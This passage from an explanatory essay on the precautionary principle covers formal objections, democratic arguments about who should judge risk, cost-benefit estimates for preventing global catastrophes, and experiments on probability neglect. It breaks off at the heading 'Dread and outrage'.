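The proofs apply only when people can judge that one catastrophe is more likely than another, so they don't cover complete ignorance. Stefánsson thinks we are almost never that ignorant. He argues that people can make such comparisons even without a reliable model. For instance, scientists might judge that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth would make a climate catastrophe less likely, without knowing by how much.

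Boyer-Kassem thinks the most interesting cases are the ones Peterson's framework leaves out. The framework requires a list of the possible outcomes, but nobody had foreseen some of the best-known environmental harms, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Stefánsson accepts this limit but replies that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule for such cases, cautious or otherwise. The proofs also concern the preferences of a single planner, so they have no bearing on whether citizens are entitled to decide. However, if citizens choose a fixed ceiling on risk, their officials will face the problem with the pesticides.

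Defenders of precaution can avoid the contradictions by giving up one of the conditions. In 2021, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed giving up trade-offs. In their *lexical* model, we choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie, as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. The government in the earlier example would always prefer policy 0, so its preferences could not run in a circle. *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha 2023) extends the model to several possible catastrophes. If these are equally bad, we minimise the expected number, which gives us a way to choose when both options are dangerous.

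Under the lexical utility model, a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of catastrophe outweighs any benefit, however large. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, shows that the model is also extremely sensitive to what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose a government facing an epidemic regards 5,000 patients in intensive care as catastrophic. Its experts agree that there will be at most 4,999 without a lockdown, and it decides that the economic gain from avoiding one justifies the risk. Then a maverick whom nobody much trusts predicts 5,000. Since he might be right, no economic gain can now justify avoiding a lockdown.

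The government could reply that the boundary is vague, so one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. But it would then keep accepting one more patient for a large enough gain until the number was clearly catastrophic, and its preferences would be circular. It could avoid this by refusing both options whenever the boundary was unclear, but then it would be unable to act. Stefánsson grants that the lexical model may still work better in practice than trying to calculate expected values from very poor information.

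Other ways out have different drawbacks. Few people would give up transitivity, since a rule whose recommendations go round in circles is little help in making a choice. Someone could use the principle only under complete ignorance, but it would be odd to abandon it on learning which option was more likely to end in catastrophe. The requirement to judge policies one at a time seems the easiest to give up. As Stefánsson notes, many other rules also give different answers for single decisions and for a long series. A government could set a limit for a whole class of activities and keep a running total, although it would have to guess what people will propose later.

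### Pascal's wager and opposite possibilities

A separate puzzle arises when the probability is tiny and the harm is enormous. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that we should try to believe in God, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite sacrifice. Someone who demands precaution against every possible catastrophe reasons in much the same way. The philosopher Neil Manson drew this comparison in 2002, and Rendall finds a similar wager in Weitzman's argument about climate change.

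Pascal's argument faces two well-known objections. One is that some other god might exist and punish people for believing in Pascal's, so belief could bring an infinite loss as well as an infinite gain. The other, from the philosopher Alan Hájek, is that someone who ignored the wager and went for a hamburger would still have some chance of ending up a believer. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so going for the hamburger would be as good a choice as trying to believe.

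Rendall's example, described earlier, in which cutting emissions leads to a depression and eventually to nuclear war, comes from Manson. The example corresponds to the rival god. For almost any precaution, someone can invent an unlikely chain of events by which it causes the kind of disaster it should prevent.

Treating the losses as finite lets us compare the probabilities, as with Weitzman's theorem. Rendall adds that we often have no more reason to expect disaster from acting than from not acting, in which case it makes sense to ignore both possibilities.

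But opposite possibilities are unlikely to cancel exactly. Rendall adapts an example from Jon Elster in which television signals attract visitors from space, who might save the Earth or destroy it. Suppose that, on a vague hunch, we think broadcasting raises the overall chance of extinction by one in a billion. On Broome's estimate, extinction would prevent tens of trillions of lives. Even if the number is only ten trillion, the expected loss from broadcasting is 10,000 lives. Rendall concedes that asking whether to stop broadcasting sounds absurd, but suggests that this may be only because we are used to television.

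### Ignoring very small risks

We could dismiss the aliens by adopting a de minimis threshold, a probability below which we ignore a risk. Nobody has time to investigate every remote danger, and a threshold would let regulators concentrate on the serious ones.

Some philosophers also use a threshold to deal with the *St Petersburg game*, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize doubles as its probability halves, so each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If we ignore prizes with a probability below one in a million, the expected value is only $19.

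The threshold below which risks can be ignored is difficult to set. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, review several proposals that Peterson rejected. An exact figure such as one in a million seems arbitrary, since a risk slightly above it is hardly different. Another proposal is to ignore risks no greater than those found in nature, but natural radon is dangerous. A third is to ignore risks whose effects scientists could never detect. In Hansson's counterexample, three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, from baselines of about zero, 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Scientists could identify the victims of the first substance but could not distinguish the effect of the third from random variation, even though it is equally deadly.

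Peterson preferred a vague threshold for negligible risks. He thought everyone would agree that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, while one in a million might be borderline. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that whether a risk is negligible depends on how many people are exposed to it. A one-in-10,000 risk of death, which some people have considered negligible, would probably kill nobody in a village of 100. If everyone in a world of eight billion faced it, about 800,000 would die.

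The threshold therefore has to depend on the size of the group, but someone must still decide which group to consider. Suppose a chemical exposes eight million people, living in 8,000 towns of 1,000 people each, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each town council might ignore the risk, because the chance that anyone in the town will die is only about one in a thousand, yet about eight people would die across the country. Considering the whole population, together with all the other small risks it faces now or will face later, would solve this problem, but it would take far more work than a threshold was meant to save and more foresight than anyone has.

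Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are equally good except that one has a tiny chance of harming a child. Someone who ignored that chance would have to call the paints equally good, although the safer one is clearly better. This problem is easier to fix, because we could count tiny risks whenever two options are otherwise the same.

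Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, suggests ignoring sufficiently abnormal outcomes instead of sufficiently improbable ones. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), Lundgren and Stefánsson reject this as well, and Stefánsson argues that a tiny difference in abnormality could still reverse a decision. Other risk analysts, including Aven and Seif (2022) in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle in a risk analysis context*, defend the threshold as a practical tool, which is probably its best use. An official can reasonably use a threshold to decide which dangers to investigate first, as long as they don't take it as proof that the others are harmless.

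### The same puzzle for expected value

Critics of precaution cannot avoid the problem of the aliens by switching to expected value, which has no threshold for ignoring a risk. They could reply that people who are never born don't count, but with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss would still be eight lives. They could also argue that one in a billion is far too high a probability for a mere hunch. Even if ten trillion future lives count, lowering the chance to one in a billion billion would reduce the expected loss from 10,000 lives to 0.00001.

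This second reply is probably right, but there is no evidence to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a billion billion. A threshold doesn't remove the difficulty, since someone still has to judge whether a danger falls above or below it. A knowledge condition handles the aliens better, because a regulator could dismiss them for lack of evidence without estimating their probability, as the judges in *Pfizer* would dismiss a purely hypothetical risk. But the regulator would also have to dismiss a real danger that nobody had yet studied.

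## Political arguments for precaution as an answer to democratic demands

Most of the rules considered so far cannot be applied without a further judgement. Expected-value reasoning needs a value for the catastrophe, α-maxmin needs a degree of pessimism, and Steel's principle needs a standard of evidence. Defenders of the democratic reading think citizens are entitled to make these judgements, or at least to have a say in them. They give several reasons, and one can accept some and reject others.

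### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The simplest political argument is that the acceptable level of risk depends on values, and in a democracy citizens choose the values. On the standard account, as Kurtulmuş describes it in *The Democratization of Science*, the public sets society's ends and scientists explain how to pursue them, a division much like the one the courts make. In the going-ahead example, scientists would estimate the probability of catastrophe, and citizens would assign the values of +10 to success and −10,000 to catastrophe.

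This is hard to deny. An engineer may be an expert on reactors but have no special insight into how many jobs would make up for a poisoned river. But the argument doesn't favour caution. If citizens decided that the catastrophe was worth only −1,000, the break-even probability would rise from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. The argument is also compatible with the decision-theoretic reading, because an analyst can maximise expected value using the citizens' values.

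Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, argues that scientists cannot assess risks without making value judgements, contrary to the standard account. They have to decide how to weigh different kinds of harm against each other and against the benefits. Equally authoritative studies of energy, chemicals and genetic modification can reach very different results because they start from different assumptions. Stirling thinks established interests are best placed to get regulators to adopt the assumptions that suit them, and he values precaution partly because it brings such choices into the open. He accepts that people on all sides try to pass off their assumptions as science, so campaigners should have to state theirs too.

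In *Precautionary Governance and the Limits of Scientific Knowledge*, Oren Perez considers calls to apply the precautionary principle to nanotechnology. Lawyers have not agreed on the principle's harm condition, knowledge condition or remedy, and Perez argues that science, economics and philosophy cannot provide them. He therefore treats the principle as a framework for making political decisions about risk.

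Vagueness alone is a weak reason for this, because judges have gradually given content to terms like "reasonable care" without asking the public what they mean. Perez doesn't claim that his interpretation is the only possible one, and he relies partly on what people in a democracy expect of those who govern risk. Officials had not met that expectation for nanotechnology. He reports that most commentators thought public participation had generally made a negligible difference to the decisions.

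### When citizens disagree about the probability

Citizens can agree about values and still disagree about what to do. Suppose three equally large groups would each gain 10 if the project succeeded and lose 10,000 in a catastrophe. One group thinks catastrophe is impossible, while the other two put its probability at 0.12 per cent.

| | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of going ahead | Preferred option |
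|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 10 | Go ahead |
| Group B | 0.12% | −2 | Hold back |
| Group C | 0.12% | −2 | Hold back |
| Average of the three | 0.08% | 2 | Go ahead |

An analyst who gives the three estimates equal weight would go ahead with the project, but a vote would stop it by two to one. The results differ because the average reflects how much group A expects to gain, while a vote counts only how many people are on each side.

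The claim that values belong to citizens doesn't support groups B and C here, because everyone has the same values. It would support them if all three groups accepted a probability of 0.08 per cent but B and C thought the catastrophe 50 per cent worse, at −15,000. Going ahead would again be worth about −2 to them, and they would again win the vote. They would then be making a value judgement, which the standard account leaves to citizens, whereas in the original example they may be wrong about a fact.

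The analyst should also ask where the estimates came from. If groups B and C both got theirs from the same newspaper article, there are only two independent estimates, and the average falls to 0.06 per cent. If group A got its estimate from the company that wants to build the project, that estimate deserves less weight. Once group A's weight drops below about a sixth, the average rises above the break-even probability and the analyst agrees with the majority. These are reasonable adjustments, but groups B and C may not trust the analyst to make them.

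Group A could also try to win over the other two groups. If it gave each of them slightly more than 2 of the 10 units it expects to gain, all three groups would expect to benefit. The analyst's calculation shows that this bargain is possible, but nobody has to make it. If the project goes ahead without payment, two-thirds of the population will face a danger that they don't think is worth it.

### Restricting research because people are afraid

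Pamuk gives a reason to take groups B and C seriously even if they cannot prove that the project is dangerous. Her article *Risk and Fear* starts with a common argument that scientists should not research technologies such as killer robots and geoengineering, because the research will lead to their use and there are decisive moral reasons not to use them. This slippery-slope argument is hard to prove or disprove because nobody knows what the research will lead to. Pamuk accepts this, and asks what a society may do while it remains uncertain.

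A decision theorist would try to estimate the probability of each step. If research has a one-in-ten chance of leading to use, and use has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing catastrophe, the research carries a risk of one in a thousand. *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends precautionary slippery-slope arguments and identifies what makes them stronger or weaker. The possibility that research will reveal dangers in time to prevent them should weaken these arguments, because a society that stops the research may also lose the warning.

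Pamuk (2022), in *Politics and expertise*, starts from the ethics of research on human subjects. Most people accept that authorities may restrict an experiment that could harm its participants. Restricting one because its findings could harm society is much more controversial, but Pamuk considers this distinction morally arbitrary. Research on lethal pathogens shows why, since an accident could kill people who never volunteered.

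The comparison also helps explain why fear might count before there is evidence of danger. A volunteer can refuse to join a drug trial because she is frightened, without showing that the drug is unsafe. If a new technology makes the whole population part of an experiment, perhaps the population may refuse on the same terms. But the volunteer's refusal mainly affects her, while a public refusal also binds patients who would gladly have taken the risk for a cure. Public fear therefore seems to be only one reason for restriction, and a weaker one when other people lose a lot from the restriction. Pamuk claims only that restricting research on such grounds can be permissible.

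If a decision theorist counted fear as a harm, a little anxiety would be enough to stop the three groups' project, since its average expected value is only 2. But the government could then remove the objection by calming people with advertising, without making the project any safer. Pamuk thinks those who bear the risks must have a say in the decision, which advertising wouldn't give them.

She also defends a democratic right to withdraw public funding from some research with high risk and high uncertainty, partly because taxpayers pay for most basic research and so have a stake in it. This funding argument gives them no control over private laboratories. Her argument from risk applies to private laboratories too, but stopping their work would require a ban, which restricts scientists' freedom more than withdrawing funding does.

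Pamuk says that freedom of inquiry has to be balanced against the risk of harm. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) discuss limits on communicating research that people could misuse. They think censorship can sometimes be justified, but worry that regulators will use simplistic cost-benefit reasoning to excuse too much of it, so they look to free-speech theory for safeguards. Similar safeguards would be at least as necessary if regulators could cite public fear as a reason for censorship.

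In the Social Science Space interview *Zeynep Pamuk and the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk complains about how the United States handled research on lethal pathogens. The Obama administration imposed a moratorium, which the government reversed three years later. She had great difficulty finding out why, or whether anyone had decided that the research was now safe. Officials could answer this complaint by explaining their decision in public, whether or not they shared the public's fears.

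### Precaution as a political principle

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept one of the critics' main points, that caution isn't essential to good decision-making. People sometimes have good reasons, even moral ones, to put a possible gain ahead of safety, as heroes do. They argue that precaution becomes obligatory only when someone imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. The harm need not be severe. They think it is wrong to play Russian roulette on someone else's head even with a water pistol.

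They used the example of motor traffic to show that governments don't treat this moral obligation as absolute. They therefore place the precautionary principle in politics, where the question is "What shall we do, given our ends and the means at our disposal?" In their view, a political principle creates a requirement that holds unless it conflicts with another political requirement, such as economic welfare.

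To make this usable, the two philosophers propose that each community agree on an *argumentation scheme*, a standard pattern of argument with a set of questions for testing it. Someone who wanted a precaution would have to argue that an activity threatens a certain kind of damage. Others would then ask how plausible the link is, how much the damage matters and how far the activity's benefits could compensate for it. If the community accepted the premises, the government would have to act on the conclusion. The philosophers try the scheme out on European travel restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic and on nuclear waste in the Irish Sea.

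With the three groups, the scheme would require A to explain why catastrophe is impossible and B and C to explain where 0.12 per cent came from. This might well change some minds, but if the groups still disagreed afterwards, they would need a vote, an average or some other way to decide whether to accept the premises.

The proposal is also less democratic than it first appears. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar recommend public debate because they expect it to help governments choose well. They call this an empirical hypothesis and say they do not rely on debate to make the scheme legitimate. If a committee of experts served the community's ends better, governments would have much less reason to consult the public. This makes their account quite close to decision theory, with the community's goals as the values.

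### Rules of evidence and better questions

In *The Politics of Certainty*, John (2019) interprets the precautionary principle as a "social epistemic rule", a rule about which claims officials may act on. He argues that policy-makers should sometimes act on claims that scientists have not established. His argument draws on the problem of *inductive risk*. Anyone deciding whether to accept a claim might accept a false one or reject a true one, and how much evidence they should demand depends partly on which mistake would be worse. A scientist might want very strong evidence before announcing that a pesticide harms bees, while a minister could reasonably suspend its use for a year on weaker evidence.

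Fairness can count against acting early. If an official bans a product on a hunch, the company can complain that another official would have had a different hunch. Established science gives everyone a standard they can know in advance. John suggests that procedural fairness may therefore give policy-makers reasons to be very reluctant to act on unestablished claims. Limiting precaution to major environmental or public-health disasters may be a way to address this concern. The people whose work a precaution restricts are also citizens, with their own claims against the government.

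Public rules can also contain hidden value judgements. Cairns, in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*, examines the World Health Organization's (WHO) response to H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, in 2009. Its 2003 guidance had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". The WHO dropped those words in May 2009 and declared H1N1 a pandemic in June, which was a strong recommendation to governments to respond. The illness was mild overall. The WHO later said it had changed only a description, but Cairns treats the change as a redefinition.

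The WHO's Director-General made the declaration with advice from a committee of 15 experts, who met in private. Nobody outside the committee knows how they weighed a needless alarm against a late one. Cairns suggests that a democratic process could set the definition, as a legislature writes a law, and that scientists could then apply it to each outbreak, as judges do. This would give the public some control without scientists having to consult the public about every judgement. It would probably work less well for an unprecedented catastrophe, because the people who wrote the definition might not have imagined anything like it.

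Katie Steele (not the Daniel Steel of the proportionality test) instead treats precaution as a guide to setting up a decision, after which people can apply the standard decision rules (*The precautionary principle*, 2006). She says analysts should compare an act with the feasible alternatives and include all its possible outcomes, even scientifically uncertain ones. She thinks these parts of good decision-making go beyond formal decision theory and that people often neglect them.

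Finding a new option can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose someone points out that a smaller version of the project would be worth 8 instead of 10 and carry a tenth of the risk. Groups B and C would put its probability of catastrophe at 0.012 per cent and its expected value at about 6.8. All three groups would prefer the smaller project to nothing, and its average expected value would be about 7.2, compared with 2 for the original. A good analyst could have thought of the smaller project alone, so Steele's argument supports consulting citizens only if they are likely to notice options or outcomes that the analyst would miss.

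### Justifying a risk to each person

The stranger in the game of Russian roulette has a legitimate complaint, however the total benefits and harms add up. According to Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, Petrenko and McArthur base precaution on duties and the idea of a contract rather than on consequences. Contractualist philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon hold, roughly, that a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. They consider each person's objection separately, so a small convenience to many people need not outweigh a grave harm to one.

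Suppose 1,000 people share the project's benefit and danger equally, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.08 per cent. Each stands to gain 0.01 units or lose 10, for an expected gain of about 0.002, and has little reason to object. Suppose instead that 500 of them would receive the whole benefit and the other 500 would suffer the whole loss. The total expected value is still about 2, but each of the exposed people has a 0.08 per cent chance of losing 20 and gains nothing, so they could reasonably object. Compensating them in advance for their expected loss of 0.016 each would cost 8 of the 10 units of benefit, which the people who benefit could barely afford.

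Philosophers disagree about whether to consider such objections before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, a driver imposes a tiny risk on each pedestrian, who also benefits from being able to travel. Afterwards, a dying pedestrian could say that nobody else's convenience was worth her life. If that objection were decisive, motor traffic would be impermissible, because someone is almost certain to die. But if only objections made beforehand count, people could justify many deaths by spreading the risk across enough people. Considering objections beforehand seems more workable for everyday risks, at least if the people exposed share in the benefits.

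Justifying a risk to each person may require less caution about extinction than an expected-value calculation that counts everyone who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites about 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States, or a risk of about 0.12 per cent per person over ten years. Someone who accepts that risk might also accept a 0.08 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe if the benefits were good enough. But a catastrophe could kill everyone at once and prevent later generations from existing, and no individual's objection includes that whole loss.

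### Sunstein, Kahan and the meaning of public fear

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that governments should respond to public fear with deliberation guided by cost-benefit analysis. He thinks democratic governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. Fear can spread from person to person, but a cost-benefit analysis makes people consider the consequences on both sides, including those nobody has been worrying about. Officials and citizens can then discuss what to do, and they don't have to choose the option with the highest net benefit.

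Dan Kahan and his co-authors criticised this view in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book. They argued that people's fears often express their ideas about how society should work. Someone who values free enterprise may doubt an environmental danger because accepting it would justify restrictions on business, while someone who distrusts business may find the same danger easy to believe. Experts who dismiss these fears as errors may therefore also dismiss the values behind them. Kahan and his co-authors favoured public deliberation in which people with different outlooks could consider the evidence without feeling that their way of life was threatened.

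Sunstein replied that this kind of thinking leads to error, because people pick up beliefs from those around them and their moral commitments distort their judgement of facts. A government can respect someone's dislike of big business without accepting their estimate of how many people a chemical will kill.

In the three-group example, Sunstein is right that the probability of catastrophe doesn't depend on anyone's politics. If groups B and C chose 0.12 per cent because they dislike the company, the analyst should give their estimate less weight. But Kahan and his colleagues have a good point that this could overlook what groups B and C really object to, which may be a private company having so much power over their lives. They can't express that objection in a probability estimate. Experts also have political outlooks, so the analyst should look just as closely at why group A chose zero.

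Pamuk's proposed *science court* would try to deal with facts and values together. Arthur Kantrowitz had suggested a court where only scientists would take part, to resolve their disagreements about facts while keeping values strictly separate. In Pamuk's version, scientists argue for two competing policies and question each other, and a randomly selected jury of citizens chooses one of the policies. She thinks this might have helped in early 2020, when American health officials all advised against masks and then reversed their advice. If people had heard scientists disagree, the change might have surprised them less.

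Pamuk agrees that the jurors would need some scientific literacy, though not a doctorate. A choice between two policies could also exclude a better third one, such as the smaller version of the project. The most persuasive scientists may not have the best evidence, so a jury would still benefit from a written analysis of the kind Sunstein recommends.

### Paying to prevent catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis to argue for much more precaution than governments now take. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they focus on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Combining estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk from these sources at 17 per cent or more over a century. If the risk is constant over time, it is about 1.85 per cent per decade, and the average American has about a 1 per cent chance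 of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

They propose a set of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

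- A catastrophe that killed five billion of the world's nine billion people would give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. Reducing its probability by 0.1 points would save an expected 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today.

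The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation leaves out foreigners, smaller disasters and the value of future generations. The weakest step is the assumption that the precautions would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It rests on Shulman and Thornley's judgement that, across a huge number of worlds like ours, the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. On their other assumptions, the precautions would fail the test if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

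Shulman and Thornley contrast policy based on cost-benefit analysis with policy based on the view that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The second kind of policy might require permanently isolated colonies, higher taxes, and cuts to pensions and medical care, all for tiny reductions in risk. They call it *democratically unacceptable*, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. Cost-benefit analysis is based largely on what citizens are willing to pay, so it rarely recommends sacrifices much greater than their own interests justify. People who care about the distant future can still try to persuade others to pay for more, such as refuges that would help civilisation recover.

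Being willing to pay for a policy is different from having a say in it. American agencies estimate the value of a life mainly from the extra wages people receive for dangerous jobs. Those workers chose their jobs, at least to some extent, so their wages may not show what they would demand from someone who exposed them to a danger without asking. If people would demand more, the case for prevention is stronger, and the wage figures don't fully represent what citizens want.

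Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small and influential group has built its own values into research on human extinction. Under a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a permanent failure to reach technological maturity counts as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would therefore fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably not regard these outcomes as similar.

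Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous to rely on one unrepresentative view when nobody knows which moral theory is right, particularly if its supporters have money and access to governments. They don't claim that such a view must be false. They recommend studying how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, and using deliberation among a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking.

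Shulman and Thornley avoid much of this criticism because they count deaths and don't rely on a vision of a technological future. They also agree that governments shouldn't base policy on values that most citizens reject. However, their estimates of the risk come largely from the small field that Cremer and Kemp criticise, and citizens influence the result only through the price of a life. But Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that researchers know little about what most people want from the distant future, so they can't be sure that wider participation would produce the risk-averse policy they favour.

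### Bold majorities and people without a vote

Majorities may want to take more risk than an analyst would. If the three estimates are instead 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3 per cent, the average is about 0.13 per cent, so the analyst now recommends holding back, but two of the three groups vote to go ahead. The results differ because a simple majority vote follows the middle estimate, while expected value depends on the average. If most people think a disaster is nearly impossible and a minority thinks it fairly likely, voting tends to produce less caution than averaging.

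A defender of the democratic reading could accept this, since the right to decide includes the right to take risks. Citizens could then choose precaution, but the precautionary principle would no longer tell them to. Alternatively, the defender could say that a majority may refuse a risk but may not impose one on a minority that objects. This rule protects the third group, but it lets any sufficiently worried minority stop a vaccine as well as a reactor, even if other people would die without the vaccine.

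Foreigners and future people can't vote. Pamuk mentions research with risks of "planetary scope" and wants those who bear the risks to have a say, but a national vote or a jury of local citizens would leave out most of those people. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar hold that a good political decision serves the community's own ends. If a community doesn't care what happens abroad, they could call its policy immoral but would find it harder to call it politically wrong.

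Expected-value reasoning has the advantage that it lets an analyst count people whom nobody can consult. Buchak offers another way to represent them, which is to presume a cautious attitude to risk. Neither approach gives these people any power over the decision, so the analyst or the government still has to choose to protect them. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost of prevention. By their conservative figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be worth funding for a coalition. At least more of the people at risk would then have a government that took part in the decision.

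People can also manufacture fear. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar report that some have invoked precaution to get rid of competitors who couldn't afford the procedures needed to show that their products were harmless. Others have manufactured uncertainty to delay action against real threats to health and the environment. If public fear or calm is enough to decide whether a project continues, its rivals have a reason to frighten people and its owners have a reason to reassure them. Asking citizens for their reasons, through a jury or an argumentation scheme, should make both tactics harder.

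A time limit would help too. A government could stop the research for two years because people were afraid, fund independent study of the danger, and require evidence before renewing the restriction. A false alarm would then delay the technology by two years instead of preventing it altogether. This is harder when the feared event has never happened and nobody can safely test for it. The study might end with the same three estimates, and the government would have to decide whether continued public fear was reason enough to extend the restriction.

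## Experiments, surveys and citizens' panels on small risks of disaster

A government that restricts a technology because people are afraid of it needs to know why they are afraid. Explaining the odds might help if people have misunderstood them, but probably won't if they object to someone exposing them to danger without asking. Psychologists and economists have studied several of these attitudes, mostly by asking students about small or imaginary stakes.

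### Paying to avoid an electric shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people care a lot about the difference between no chance and a small chance, but less about the differences between intermediate probabilities.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, describe an experiment in which some participants imagined a study that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and stated how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median was $7 among people who faced a 1 per cent chance of a shock and $10 among those who faced a 99 per cent chance. Other participants, who faced a possible $20 penalty instead, would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99 per cent chance of it as to avoid a 1 per cent chance.

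Under expected-value reasoning, a 99 per cent chance of a shock is 99 times as bad as a 1 per cent chance. If avoiding the larger chance is worth $10, avoiding the smaller one should be worth about 10 cents. Sunstein calls insensitivity to such differences *probability neglect*. A government that neglected probability in this way would do too much about remote dangers and too little about likely ones.

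The answers may be more sensible than they look, because waiting for a possible shock is itself unpleasant. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, cite an older experiment in which people's heart rates were the same whether the chance of a shock was 50 or 100 per cent. If avoiding the anxious wait is worth $6.97 and avoiding the shock is worth $3.06, someone who maximised expected value would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance, as the participants did.

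The wider theory is also in some doubt. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated another experiment from the same article, in which 40 participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. In the original, 70 per cent preferred the kiss when they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting what they chose, compared with 35 per cent when they were certain to get it. Among 7,218 new participants, the figures were 47 and 51 per cent, a small difference in the opposite direction. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists no other attempt to repeat the article's experiments. The failed replication concerned a pleasant outcome, so it doesn't refute the shock result, but it is a reason not to rely on that result alone.

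### Side effects and worst cases

Pachur and his co-authors had the same 40 students at the University of Basel make both emotional and unemotional choices. They first asked the students how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as fever or insomnia. The students then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause different side effects, and between gambles in which they might lose the sums they had named.

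For example, a student might pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. The first drug has a 15 per cent chance of causing fever, and the second has a 10 per cent chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.5 francs, so someone who maximises expected value should choose the second drug. Someone who follows maximin should choose the first, because fever is less bad than insomnia.

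The students' preference between drugs was the reverse of their preference between the matching gambles 46 per cent of the time. For gambles with money, expected value best described the choices of 60 per cent of the students and maximin those of 5 per cent. For drugs, the figures were 30 and 45 per cent. In a later study of 96 students, the share whose choices fitted maximin rose from 21 per cent for money to 76 per cent for drugs.

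In the later study, the students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. When choosing between gambles, they looked at both equally often. When choosing between drugs, they looked at outcomes about 4.5 times per problem and at probabilities 4.0 times, so they still looked at the probabilities, even if they gave them less weight. Pachur and colleagues also found that a more complicated model, in which people distort probabilities without ignoring them, fitted the drug choices about as well as maximin.

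The prices may also be misleading. The median student would pay only 50 francs to avoid memory loss that was certain to occur, five times as much as to avoid fatigue. If students regarded memory loss as 100 times worse than fatigue, they could be right to accept a much higher chance of fatigue to avoid it. Their choices would maximise expected value by their own values, but would look like maximin to a researcher who trusted the prices. The researchers got similar results using ratings of how upset each side effect would make people, but those ratings ran only from 1 to 10, so they could also have understated the difference. The clicks are useful extra evidence because they don't depend on the prices.

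Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, likewise report that fear led some subjects to focus excessively on a catastrophic outcome in a lottery. Calling that focus excessive is partly a judgement about which decision rule people ought to follow, and defenders of maximin might disagree.

### Arsenic and gruesome descriptions

Sunstein and Zeckhauser tested probability neglect with a more realistic problem. They asked law students for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in 100,000 or one in a million. Some students read only that it was a risk of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The average answers at Harvard were:

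| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in a million | $59 | $211 |

A tenfold difference in risk made about a fourfold difference in price when the cancer was described plainly, but hardly any when the description was gruesome. The median prices for the gruesome description, at both Harvard and the University of Chicago, were $100 for the larger risk and $200 for the smaller, though this reversal was far from statistically significant.

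People may reasonably pay more to avoid a gruesome cancer, because it is a worse death. Offering the same amount to remove a risk ten times smaller is much harder to defend. But the groups were tiny, and one had only 13 students. The students' answer options also stopped at "$800 or more", so someone who would pay $200 to remove the smaller risk could not say they would pay ten times as much to remove the larger one.

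Answers like these are a poor basis for cost-benefit analysis. Paying $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of cancer implies a price of $10 million per case prevented, while paying $200 to remove a one-in-a-million risk implies $200 million. If an agency took the price of a life in Shulman and Thornley's calculation from a survey about tiny risks, the result could depend heavily on which risk the survey described.

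### Dread and outrage

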